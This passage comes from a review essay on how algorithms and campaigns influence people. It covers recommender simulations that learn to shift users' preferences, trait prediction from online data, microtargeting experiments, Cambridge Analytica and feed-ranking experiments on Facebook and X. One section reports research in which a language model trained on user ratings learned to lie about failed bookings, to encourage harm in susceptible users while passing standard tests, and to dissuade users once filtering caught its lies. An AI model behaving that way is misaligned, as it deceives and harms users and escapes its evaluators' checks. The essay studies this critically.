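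In the actual simulation, the advantage was much less clear. A simple policy that chose the first ten articles at random and then stuck with the most-clicked source earned similar rewards. Q-learning still settled on tampering each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. The comparison is imperfect because the simple policy's ten random choices include about three opposing articles, which polarize users a little by accident.

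The result depends on the polarizing effect, which Kasirzadeh and Evans built into the simulation based on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization. They call their model "greatly simplified". The experiment shows that an ordinary algorithm will find and use such an effect if it exists, but not how strong the effect is in real readers.

### Incentives that a short horizon hides

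Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that training a recommender to maximize only the next click can fail to stop it from learning to change its users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A news recommender can cause one by driving some users away or by changing the interests of those who stay. Such shifts are not always harmful. A collision alarm, for example, changes its own data when it prevents collisions. But a recommender that is meant to get better at predicting users can instead improve its score by making them more predictable.

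Krueger and colleagues first tested this with a small game in which a player who cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A learner that values only the present should never cooperate, and ordinary learners didn't. They then trained many learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation often spread because learners that happened to cooperate had better scores when the replacements were made. Even without replacements, a Q-learning agent with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs.

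In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection among 20 recommenders made click predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests shift faster and further. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate. Rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the game but not in the news service. Krueger and colleagues stress that shifts occur in this simulation "by construction", so the experiment tests only whether selection increases them.

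A company does something similar when it runs several versions of its feed for a few months and keeps the one with the best figures, even if each version predicts only the next click. A short horizon in the ranking model is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

### Penalizing shifts in preference

Another remedy is to reward the recommender for the engagement predicted by a model of the user's original tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a system would keep withholding political articles from someone who had become interested in politics independently of the recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to allow for natural change in preferences. They trained a neural network on records of what a system had offered and what users chose. The network inferred users' preferences and simulated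 how they would change under a recommender not yet deployed. The researchers had to assume how preferences lead to choices, but not how preferences change.

They then defined two "safe" references: the preferences a user started with, and those the user would develop if shown random content. They judged the items each user chose by both references and by the user's preferences at the time. The penalized recommenders had to do well on all three measures. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated histories.

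| Preferences used to judge the items | Next-step | Long-horizon | Next-step, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random content | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its content had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty corrected this and reduced engagement by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising might consider it large.

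Those recommenders learned by interacting directly with the simulated users. Training recommenders on the neural network's imitation of the users worked nearly as well. The network was less reliable for detecting preference shifts. It ranked the recommenders correctly, but it estimated the unpenalized long-horizon recommender's score by initial preferences at 1.28, when the true value was −0.08. A platform relying on it would have underestimated the shift. The simulated users were easier to satisfy in certain regions of the preference scale, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose this set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to move people there.

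### Recommenders with a political reward

In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), Sparr gave recommenders a political goal, which the ones above lacked, by changing which clicks earned a reward. One recommender was rewarded only for clicks on far-left or far-right content, and another only for clicks on content near the centre. Sparr tested each on 1,000 simulated users who moved towards content near their own view, moved away from opposing content and could leave the platform if bored.

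The polarizing recommender drove the users who stayed into two groups near the extremes. It first showed mild partisans content close to their views, which raised their engagement and made them easier to influence, and then switched to extreme content. Close to half of the centrists left. Overall, users clicked on 59 percent of its recommendations and 18 percent of users left, compared with 60 and 15 percent for a recommender rewarded for any click. The depolarizing recommender did worse, at 51 and 23 percent.

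Sparr considers these losses a strong argument against deploying such a system. That may be true for a business, but an owner with a political aim might well accept a one-percentage-point drop in clicks. Sparr does not claim that anyone is using such a system or that current methods could work on real people.

### Language models trained on approval

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings faces a similar decision problem, with replies as actions and approval as reward. Developers can use such ratings in post-training, which shapes a language model's behavior after its initial training on text. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could go wrong. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users who gave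 a thumbs up or down. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated ones.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users the booking had succeeded, since they could not see the error and disliked hearing about one. It encouraged drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme. This last result falls short of steering a population, because the model pushed each user further in the direction they already leaned, not towards a chosen target.

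In those tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then ran the therapy-style conversations with a mixed population in which as few as 2 percent did. The model learned to recognize these users from cues about their character and encouraged harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of the susceptible users included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues report that the effect persisted without such hints. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2 percent susceptible users, and an average over all users can hide serious harm to such a small group.

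The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

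These models optimized over only one or two turns of conversation, so manipulation does not require a long horizon when the reward is easy to game. Training over up to ten turns was unstable and did not make the behaviour notably worse. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar harmful behaviour. All of these models are far weaker than today's best, and no real person took part. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users give feedback as the simulated ones did. That is plausible, but they did not measure how many do.

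### What platforms deploy

A real feed will behave like the simulated ones only if its content changes people in a lasting way, the changed people yield more reward, and the system optimizes over a long enough period for that extra reward to affect what it learns. The simulations assume the first two conditions. Evidence about the third has changed recently.

Much ranking is still based on predicting a user's next reaction. X released the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. X says its model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post and combines the predictions into a weighted score. The release appears to omit the weights, as the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out, so outsiders cannot tell which reactions count most.

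Other companies have built recommenders that plan further ahead. In *RecoMind*, a Pinterest paper, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement learning on a live video platform, and the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds rose by 15.81 percent. Their algorithm plans only until the user leaves, and they trained it on simulated users whose underlying interests stayed fixed during a session, so it had little opportunity to learn lasting manipulation.

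By July 2026, Pinterest was optimizing for whether people come back. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour within a session that predicts later visits. Saving items and exploring related ones in depth predicted more frequent use, while shallow browsing often did not. In its home feed, search and notifications, the company now rewards the behaviour that predicted more frequent use. This lets the algorithm optimize for results weeks away without planning that far ahead. Wang and colleagues still describe reinforcement learning as difficult to deploy.

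The Chinese video company Kuaishou tested a long-horizon method on 20 percent of users of its short-video feed. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that the method raised watch time by 0.131 percent and weekly retention by 0.021 percent. On a live-streaming feed where the goal was revenue, revenue rose by 38.64 percent.

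Gains like these do not show that anyone's preferences changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about an earlier video recommender, in which one technical correction raised watch time by 0.85 percent. The developers assumed that recommendations change users over time but did not isolate that effect, and the system might instead have become better at finding videos people already wanted. Users can also respond in ways that many simulations exclude. In the model from *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), someone who always clicks drifts towards the recommended content, but someone who gradually uses the feed less returns to their original opinion.

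### Which changes are wrong

Even a perfect measurement of preference change would not show whether the change was bad. Suppose a feed gradually teaches someone who disliked opera to love it. Their evenings of opera are wasted if judged by their old taste but enjoyable if judged by their new one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the same event can have different rewards depending on the person's current preferences. It compares eight definitions of what the system should aim for. Each definition either risks permitting influence that seems undesirable or is too cautious to be practical.

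Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, would ask people which preferences they would like to have. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recommender that changed this taste would be helpful. Carroll and colleagues' penalty could count that change as a suspicious shift, because random content would probably not have caused it. Ashton and Franklin suggest warning users how a recommendation might change them and asking for consent. They concede that a recommender could avoid this safeguard by changing which preferences people would like to have.

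*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both at each step and in total, compared with a baseline policy. These limits would catch rapid, extreme changes without requiring anyone to judge their content, but they would also slow changes that people had asked for. They would not prevent political steering, because an operator could shift a whole electorate slightly in one direction without exceeding the limits for any individual.

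## Profiling people from their data and targeting messages at them

Advertisers and political campaigns learn about people from real records, such as what they like on a social network, where they go and what they buy, much as the simulated recommenders learned about their users from clicks. They train a model to predict a trait or a vote from these records, match a message to the prediction, and test which version gets the best response. Microtargeting means choosing different messages for different people based on data about them. Researchers have shown that the predictions can be fairly accurate, but it is much less certain that matched messages persuade better than one good message sent to everyone.

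### Predicting traits from online behaviour

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) showed how much Facebook likes reveal about people. More than 58,000 volunteers provided their likes, demographic details and psychological test results. The researchers reduced each person's likes, drawn from about 55,000 different ones, to 100 numbers, much as a recommender does, and predicted traits from those numbers. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85 percent of the time. The figure was 88 percent for gay and straight men and 95 percent for African Americans and white Americans. Accuracy is lower when labelling people one at a time, at about 77 percent for party if the model's scores follow bell curves and the parties are equally large.

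Personality is harder to predict. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, summarized in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for five standard traits, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With a correlation of 0.40, an advertiser who sorted people into a more extraverted and a less extraverted half would place about 63 percent of them correctly, compared with 50 percent by chance.

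These models had to be trained on data from thousands of people whose traits were already known, but language models can now make such guesses without special training. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the comments of about 2,000 Reddit users and asked which US party each user supported. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false identifications. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect guessing 1. The model scored about 0.61 using a user's comments from a single non-political forum. When the researchers combined its most confident guesses across a user's non-political forums, the score rose to 0.80, close to the 0.83 it reached with political comments. Comments about religion, economics and science revealed more about party support than comments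 about sport or music.

The Reddit users were probably easier to classify than average, because Lee and colleagues picked people whose comments were popular in two strongly partisan forums. On a debating site where users stated their own party, the score from non-political arguments was only 0.69.

### Why a good profile may not help

Suppose the toll-road campaign has two messages. One promises shorter journeys and raises support by 5 points among drivers and 2 points among bus passengers. The other promises cleaner air and raises support by 3 points among drivers and 4 points among bus passengers. If half the town drives and half takes the bus, sending everyone the same message raises overall support by 3.5 points, whichever message is used. Sending each group the message that works better on it raises overall support by 4.5 points.

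That extra point depends on knowing who drives. If the campaign's model is right 77 percent of the time, the extra gain falls to 0.54 points, and at 63 percent it falls to 0.26. If the message about journeys worked best for both groups, even perfect knowledge of who drives would add nothing. Targeting helps only when different people respond best to different messages, and predicting people's traits doesn't show whether they do. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites a body of research suggesting that such differences are rare and that political messages tend to move most groups in similar ways.

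In two studies of donation appeals, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that messages tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly tailored messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of the studies.

### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence that matching messages to personality works comes from advertisements for ordinary products. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers select users by likes but not by personality, so the researchers chose likes that were associated with a trait in their data. Liking "Stargate", for example, was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion.

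In the largest campaign, a British beauty retailer showed introverted and extraverted women advertisements written for one group or the other, so half the combinations of audience and advertisement matched. The campaign reached 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw matching advertisements were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw mismatched ones, but this was an increase from only about 10 to 15 purchases per 100,000 women reached. Matching had no effect on clicks.

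The second campaign advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness to experience. Matching the ad to their openness made people 1.31 times as likely to install the app, mostly because of the effect on those low in openness. The third promoted a puzzle game to a fairly introverted audience. An ad text about winding down after a hard day produced roughly 1.2 times as many installs per person reached as the company's usual text about "intense action".

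The main objection is that Facebook did not assign viewers to advertisements at random. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that platforms use an advertisement's content to decide who sees it, so researchers cannot separate the effect of the advertisement from the effect of that choice. Matz and colleagues compared all four combinations of advertisement and audience, which allowed for one audience buying more or one set of advertisements being better. But Facebook could still have shown each set to different kinds of people within the same audience. The problem seems to persist, as a more recent project, *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, found signs that Meta, Facebook's owner, had not distributed the test advertisements at random.

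Even if the results are entirely due to matching, they concern advertisements for cosmetics and phone games, which can succeed without changing anyone's beliefs.

### What investigators found about Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica claimed to profile voters and target messages at them. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports that the firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, advertised its success at swaying voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities.

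Official findings support the account of how the firm got its data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the app developer Aleksandr Kogan worked with Nix and the firm in the summer of 2014. Kogan's Facebook app asked users personality questions and collected their likes, along with those of friends who had never used the app. Facebook had announced in April that it would end this kind of access, but it gave existing apps another year. The partners trained an algorithm to produce personality scores and, according to the FTC, matched the scores with US voter records. Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019) reports, from the commission's opinion, that 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app and that the firm obtained data on another 50 to 65 million through them.

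In December 2019 the commission unanimously found that the firm had used deception to harvest the data. The firm had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the complaint, so it did not contest these findings. Kogan and Nix had agreed to settle.

In October 2020 the ICO, Britain's data regulator, wrote to Parliament about an investigation it had begun in 2017. ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims* reported that the regulator had examined material seized from Cambridge Analytica and concluded that the firm had exaggerated its models and that they were probably inaccurate. The International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020) quotes the regulator as saying the methods were mainly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology".

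The letter also said that the firm was not involved in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Simchon and colleagues say it was, but the regulator had seen the firm's records, so its account seems more reliable. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) cautioned that the letter was a limited reply to questions from members of Parliament, not a full report.

The US record also has a gap. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that it could not obtain the firm's internal communications because British authorities had seized them. When asked about this in the UK Parliament, the head of the regulator said the Senate committee had never requested them from her office. None of these findings measures how many votes the firm changed, if any. A correlation of 0.4 or less between likes and personality gives some reason to doubt the firm's claims, as do the controlled tests that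 other researchers ran later.

### Controlled tests of political microtargeting

Ben Tappin and colleagues found one of the clearer advantages for targeting in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). They showed video advertisements to more than 23,000 people and measured how each affected support for an immigration bill or a universal basic income. They trained a model on these responses to predict which advertisement would work best for whom, then tested its choices on over 5,000 new people. MIT News reported in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* that choosing by a single attribute, such as party, could be 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Using more attributes, up to four, added nothing. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment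 on a less common kind of campaign.

Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write the messages instead. They asked 8,587 Americans for details such as age, religion, occupation and party, then randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group read a 200-word argument written for someone with one to nine of the reader's attributes. The second read one written for the wrong attributes, the third read a generic one, and the control group read nothing.

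| Message | Average gain in support, in points |
|---|---|
| Tailored to the reader | 4.83 |
| Generic | 6.20 |
| Tailored to the wrong attributes | 3.12 |

Overall, the difference between the tailored and generic messages could easily be due to chance. But on two of the four issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the tailored messages did clearly worse. Each additional attribute changed the effect by only 0.13 points, which could also be due to chance. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what different groups believe or reduced them to stereotypes.

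These results don't necessarily conflict with Tappin's. The model in Tappin's study had data on how thousands of people had responded to each advertisement, while GPT-4 was given only a description.

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that demographic details were the wrong data. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), they argued that tailoring a message to a trait should not help if the trait is unimportant to the person, and that personality or moral values would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their own result did not rule out gains from richer data, but answered that campaigns have demographic data and rarely have psychological profiles. That is a fair point about present campaigns, but less so about a social network or chatbot company.

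Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also tested conversation in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on schools with 1,819, GPT-4 argued against each person's view. It wrote a generic message or one tailored to the person, argued over six turns, or conducted a "motivational interview" that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change. Most approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message, and the interview was often the weakest.

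Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, which is more than half of the total effect of 2.5 points. A 70 percent gain like Tappin's would add 1.75 points to an effect of that size, just above what the study could reliably detect. The study is therefore good evidence against tailoring that doubles or triples persuasion, but weaker evidence against a modest advantage. The conversations were also short, and each person had only one.

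*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) used software that recorded the advertisements people saw on their own devices in the six weeks before the 2016 US election. The researchers identified Facebook advertisements that discouraged voting and matched the people who saw them to official turnout records. After the researchers balanced the groups on 35 characteristics, turnout was 65.9 percent among people who had seen such an advertisement and 67.8 percent among those who hadn't. The advertisements most heavily targeted non-white voters in mostly minority counties of closely contested states, and in that group turnout was about 17 points lower among those who had seen one.

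A 17-point effect would be far larger than anything in the experiments above, and there are reasons to doubt it. Advertisers may have targeted people who were already less likely to vote, for reasons the 35 characteristics didn't capture. The estimates for small groups were imprecise. Viewers' turnout also did not differ significantly from that of people who had seen no political advertisements. Kim and colleagues put the national effect at about 4.7 million votes, but that figure is 1.86 percent of all American adults, so they appear to have assumed that every adult saw such an advertisement. They acknowledge that observational data limit any conclusion about causes.

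### Richer profiles

Some studies find gains from tailoring messages to people's psychology. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes four studies with 1,788 people in which personalized ChatGPT messages had more influence than generic ones. Simchon and colleagues found an advantage for political advertisements matched to personality, but according to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, the result was that people judged the matched advertisements to be more persuasive. Someone can find an advertisement convincing without changing their mind, which is why *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes. It also notes that large studies have found little added value from microtargeting over a strong generic prompt.

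A chatbot that has talked with someone for months might profile them better than a model with ten survey answers, but more data apparently doesn't guarantee a better profile. *RealCompanion* (2026) tested whether AI systems could describe ten real people from their conversation histories. For the five shortest histories, the systems' descriptions of each person's personality and background had F1 scores between 0.68 and 0.86. For a person with more than 600,000 tokens of history (a token is a word or part of one), the scores were 0.47 to 0.55. Ten people are too few to establish a trend.

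*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) uses a person's history to predict which messages will persuade them. That prediction is closer to what an operator needs than a personality score. None of this 2026 work shows that a long personal history makes messages much more persuasive. The controlled tests above don't rule it out, because they gave the AI only a short list of facts about each person.

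### A/B testing

Campaigns can also test messages without profiling anyone. In an A/B test, a campaign randomly splits an audience, shows each part a different version of a message and keeps the version that does better. It can then test that version against a new one. This is a simple feedback loop, and it works even if the campaign doesn't know why one version does better.

Which results improve depends on what the campaign measures. Clicks and donations are easy to record and arrive within hours, but most people who donate already support the candidate. A campaign that chooses messages by the donations they bring in may get better at raising money from its supporters without persuading anyone else.

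An advertisement can get more clicks than another and still lead to fewer purchases. In the beauty retailer's campaign, the researchers showed both sets of advertisements to almost equal numbers of introverted women. The extravert version got 2,710 clicks and the introvert version 2,637, so a test that counted clicks would have slightly favoured the extravert version. But the extravert version led to only 62 purchases, compared with 121 for the introvert version.

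A shop eventually learns whether people bought something. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that political campaigns find it much harder to get reliable information about attitudes and votes, which makes it harder to keep improving their targeting. If support is near 50 percent, reliably detecting a one-point difference between two messages takes roughly 39,000 answers per message. Asking the same people before and after they see a message reduces that number, but each answer still costs money.

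Tests run through a platform's own advertising tools have the same problem as the personality experiments. The platform may show each version to different kinds of people, so a difference in results could come from the message or the choice of audience. That may not matter to a campaign that only wants more donations, but it would mislead one trying to learn which argument changes minds.

Some campaigns do measure persuasion. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 on Swayable, a testing platform. The experiments tested 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns on more than 500,000 respondents, or roughly 800 per advertisement. The advertisements differed in persuasiveness by small but meaningful amounts, and common theories of persuasion did little to predict which would do best.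 Testing therefore tells a campaign things it could not easily learn from an expert, although with 800 people per advertisement it will often pick the wrong winner when two versions are close.

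## Experiments that changed what people saw in their feeds

Whoever runs a feed decides which posts people see and how prominently, whereas an advertiser controls only its own messages. The most direct way to test that power is to change the feeds of randomly chosen users and later compare them with users whose feeds were left alone. Facebook staff took part in two early experiments of this kind. Academics have since run longer ones, first with the company's help and later without it.

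### Facebook's voting message

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed a message at the top of the feed to nearly every adult American who logged in. It encouraged them to vote, linked to polling places and had an "I Voted" button. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) compared three randomly assigned groups. About 60 million people saw the message with up to six pictures of friends who had already clicked the button. Another 611,000 saw it without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

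Clicking a button doesn't prove that someone voted, so the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' pictures than among those who saw nothing (95 percent confidence interval about 0.06 to 0.72). The message without pictures made no measurable difference, but that group was too small to rule out an effect of half a percentage point in either direction.

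The message also seemed to affect the close friends of people who saw it. Each close friend who had seen it raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.22 percentage points, while ordinary Facebook friends had no detectable influence on turnout. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, 60,000 from people who saw it and 280,000 through their close friends. Some of the influence between friends may have come from conversations away from Facebook.

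Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017). The raw difference in turnout was 0.17 percentage points, which could easily be chance. After they adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the difference was 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated 270,000 extra votes, two thirds of them through friends.

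These experiments changed people's behavior rather than their beliefs, but an operator could still alter an election by showing the voting message only to one side's supporters. If the message raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, showing it to a million supporters would yield about 3,900 extra votes. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes. Facebook assigned its messages at random, without regard to party.

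### Emotional contagion and the dispute over consent

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) explains that software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. Facebook hid positive posts from some users and negative posts from others. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being hidden whenever the user loaded the feed. For control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random.

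The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts. Hiding positive posts lowered the share of positive words by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and raised the share of negative words by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts lowered the share of negative words by 0.07 points and raised the share of positive words by 0.06 points. These effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations.

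*Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* quotes the researchers' defence that even an effect size of 0.001 "at Facebook's scale is not negligible". The total number of changed words may have been large without the change mattering to anyone. Word counts are also a weak measure of mood, since someone who reads gloomier posts may pick up their tone without feeling worse.

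The study is now better known for the objections to it. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that users had consented to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that no third party had reviewed the ethics. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that its review process did not apply because Facebook ran the experiment for its own internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US federal rule on informed consent, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with the rule's principles.

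The main academic experiments since then have asked for consent, which weakens the evidence somewhat because volunteers may differ from other users and know they are being studied. A company testing its own feed has neither problem.

### The 2020 election studies

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let outside academics change the feeds of consenting users. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* acknowledges that Meta paid the research costs. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reported that the company could not censor the findings and that the academic lead authors had the final say.

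The best-known of these studies, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the researchers had expected the change to reduce polarization, political knowledge and political participation. People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their attitudes, knowledge and offline behaviour did not detectably change.

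Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the findings "rule out even modest effects". The study could reliably detect effects as small as about 0.03 standard deviations on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. This makes it much more informative than a small study that found nothing.

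Other experiments in the project hid reshared posts, removed political advertisements or showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. None detectably changed polarization, although people who no longer saw reshared posts knew less about the news. The volunteers in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* used Facebook more than average, so the researchers weighted the results to represent ordinary adult users.

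Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed, which served as the comparison, during the chronological-feed experiment. The changes were partly meant to limit false claims of voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them. In separate Facebook data, untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent over a period that overlapped with the experiment. The finding that the ranked feed contained 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one may therefore partly reflect these temporary changes.

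According to Courthouse News, Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook was using at the time. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. The criticism seems right about untrustworthy content, but it weakens the finding on attitudes less. If the measures reduced untrustworthy content in the ranked feed, they widened the difference in such content between the two feeds, and attitudes still didn't change.

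Studies of this kind can also miss untrustworthy content, because they count only what somebody has identified. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) objects that the Meta data treat everything else as trustworthy. It reports an estimate that unflagged misleading material about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of the material fact-checkers caught.

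The more basic limit is that the participants had already used a ranked feed, many for years. Turning ranking off for three months can show whether its effects wear off in that time, but not whether it had any. Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, said in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that social media's role in increasing polarization may be overstated, but that this doesn't mean it had no such role historically.

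### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested the effects of switching users to an algorithmic feed and of switching them away from one. In 2023, X let users choose between "For you", a feed selected and ordered by an algorithm, and "Following", which showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had used the algorithmic feed beforehand and 1,206 the chronological one.

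Among those 1,206, people who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative than those who didn't switch. The difference was 0.12 SD (interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to above about 55 percent of it. On individual questions, the people who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

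Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Among the 3,759 people in this larger group, the index changed by only 0.02 SD, and the reported figures imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. This is good evidence against a full reversal, which would have been −0.12. Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off affected party identification or affective polarization. The shift in attitudes seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

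A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Gauthier and colleagues used a language model to classify each post by political leaning and by type of account, so one post can count in more than one row of the table.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
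| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The tilt towards conservative posts was fairly small, and liberal posts were still about twice as common in a study with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The bigger change was that activists and entertainers replaced news outlets. The experiment can't show which of these differences changed people's opinions.

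Gauthier and colleagues attribute the one-way effect to the accounts people follow. Among participants who had started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0 percent of those who had not switched. The increase was clearest for conservative activists. If those who switched had gone back to the chronological feed, their feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who never switched. People who left the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had added there, so in control terms, the input continues after the controller stops acting. This could also explain why the 2020 studies found no effect from turning ranking off.

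The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the effect itself. The researchers did not randomly assign people to follow activists, so they can't show that following them changed opinions. The positive result also comes entirely from the quarter of participants who had chosen the chronological feed over the default. They were older, more educated and heavier users of X than the rest. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who like to control their own feeds may react differently to an algorithm for reasons the survey didn't record.

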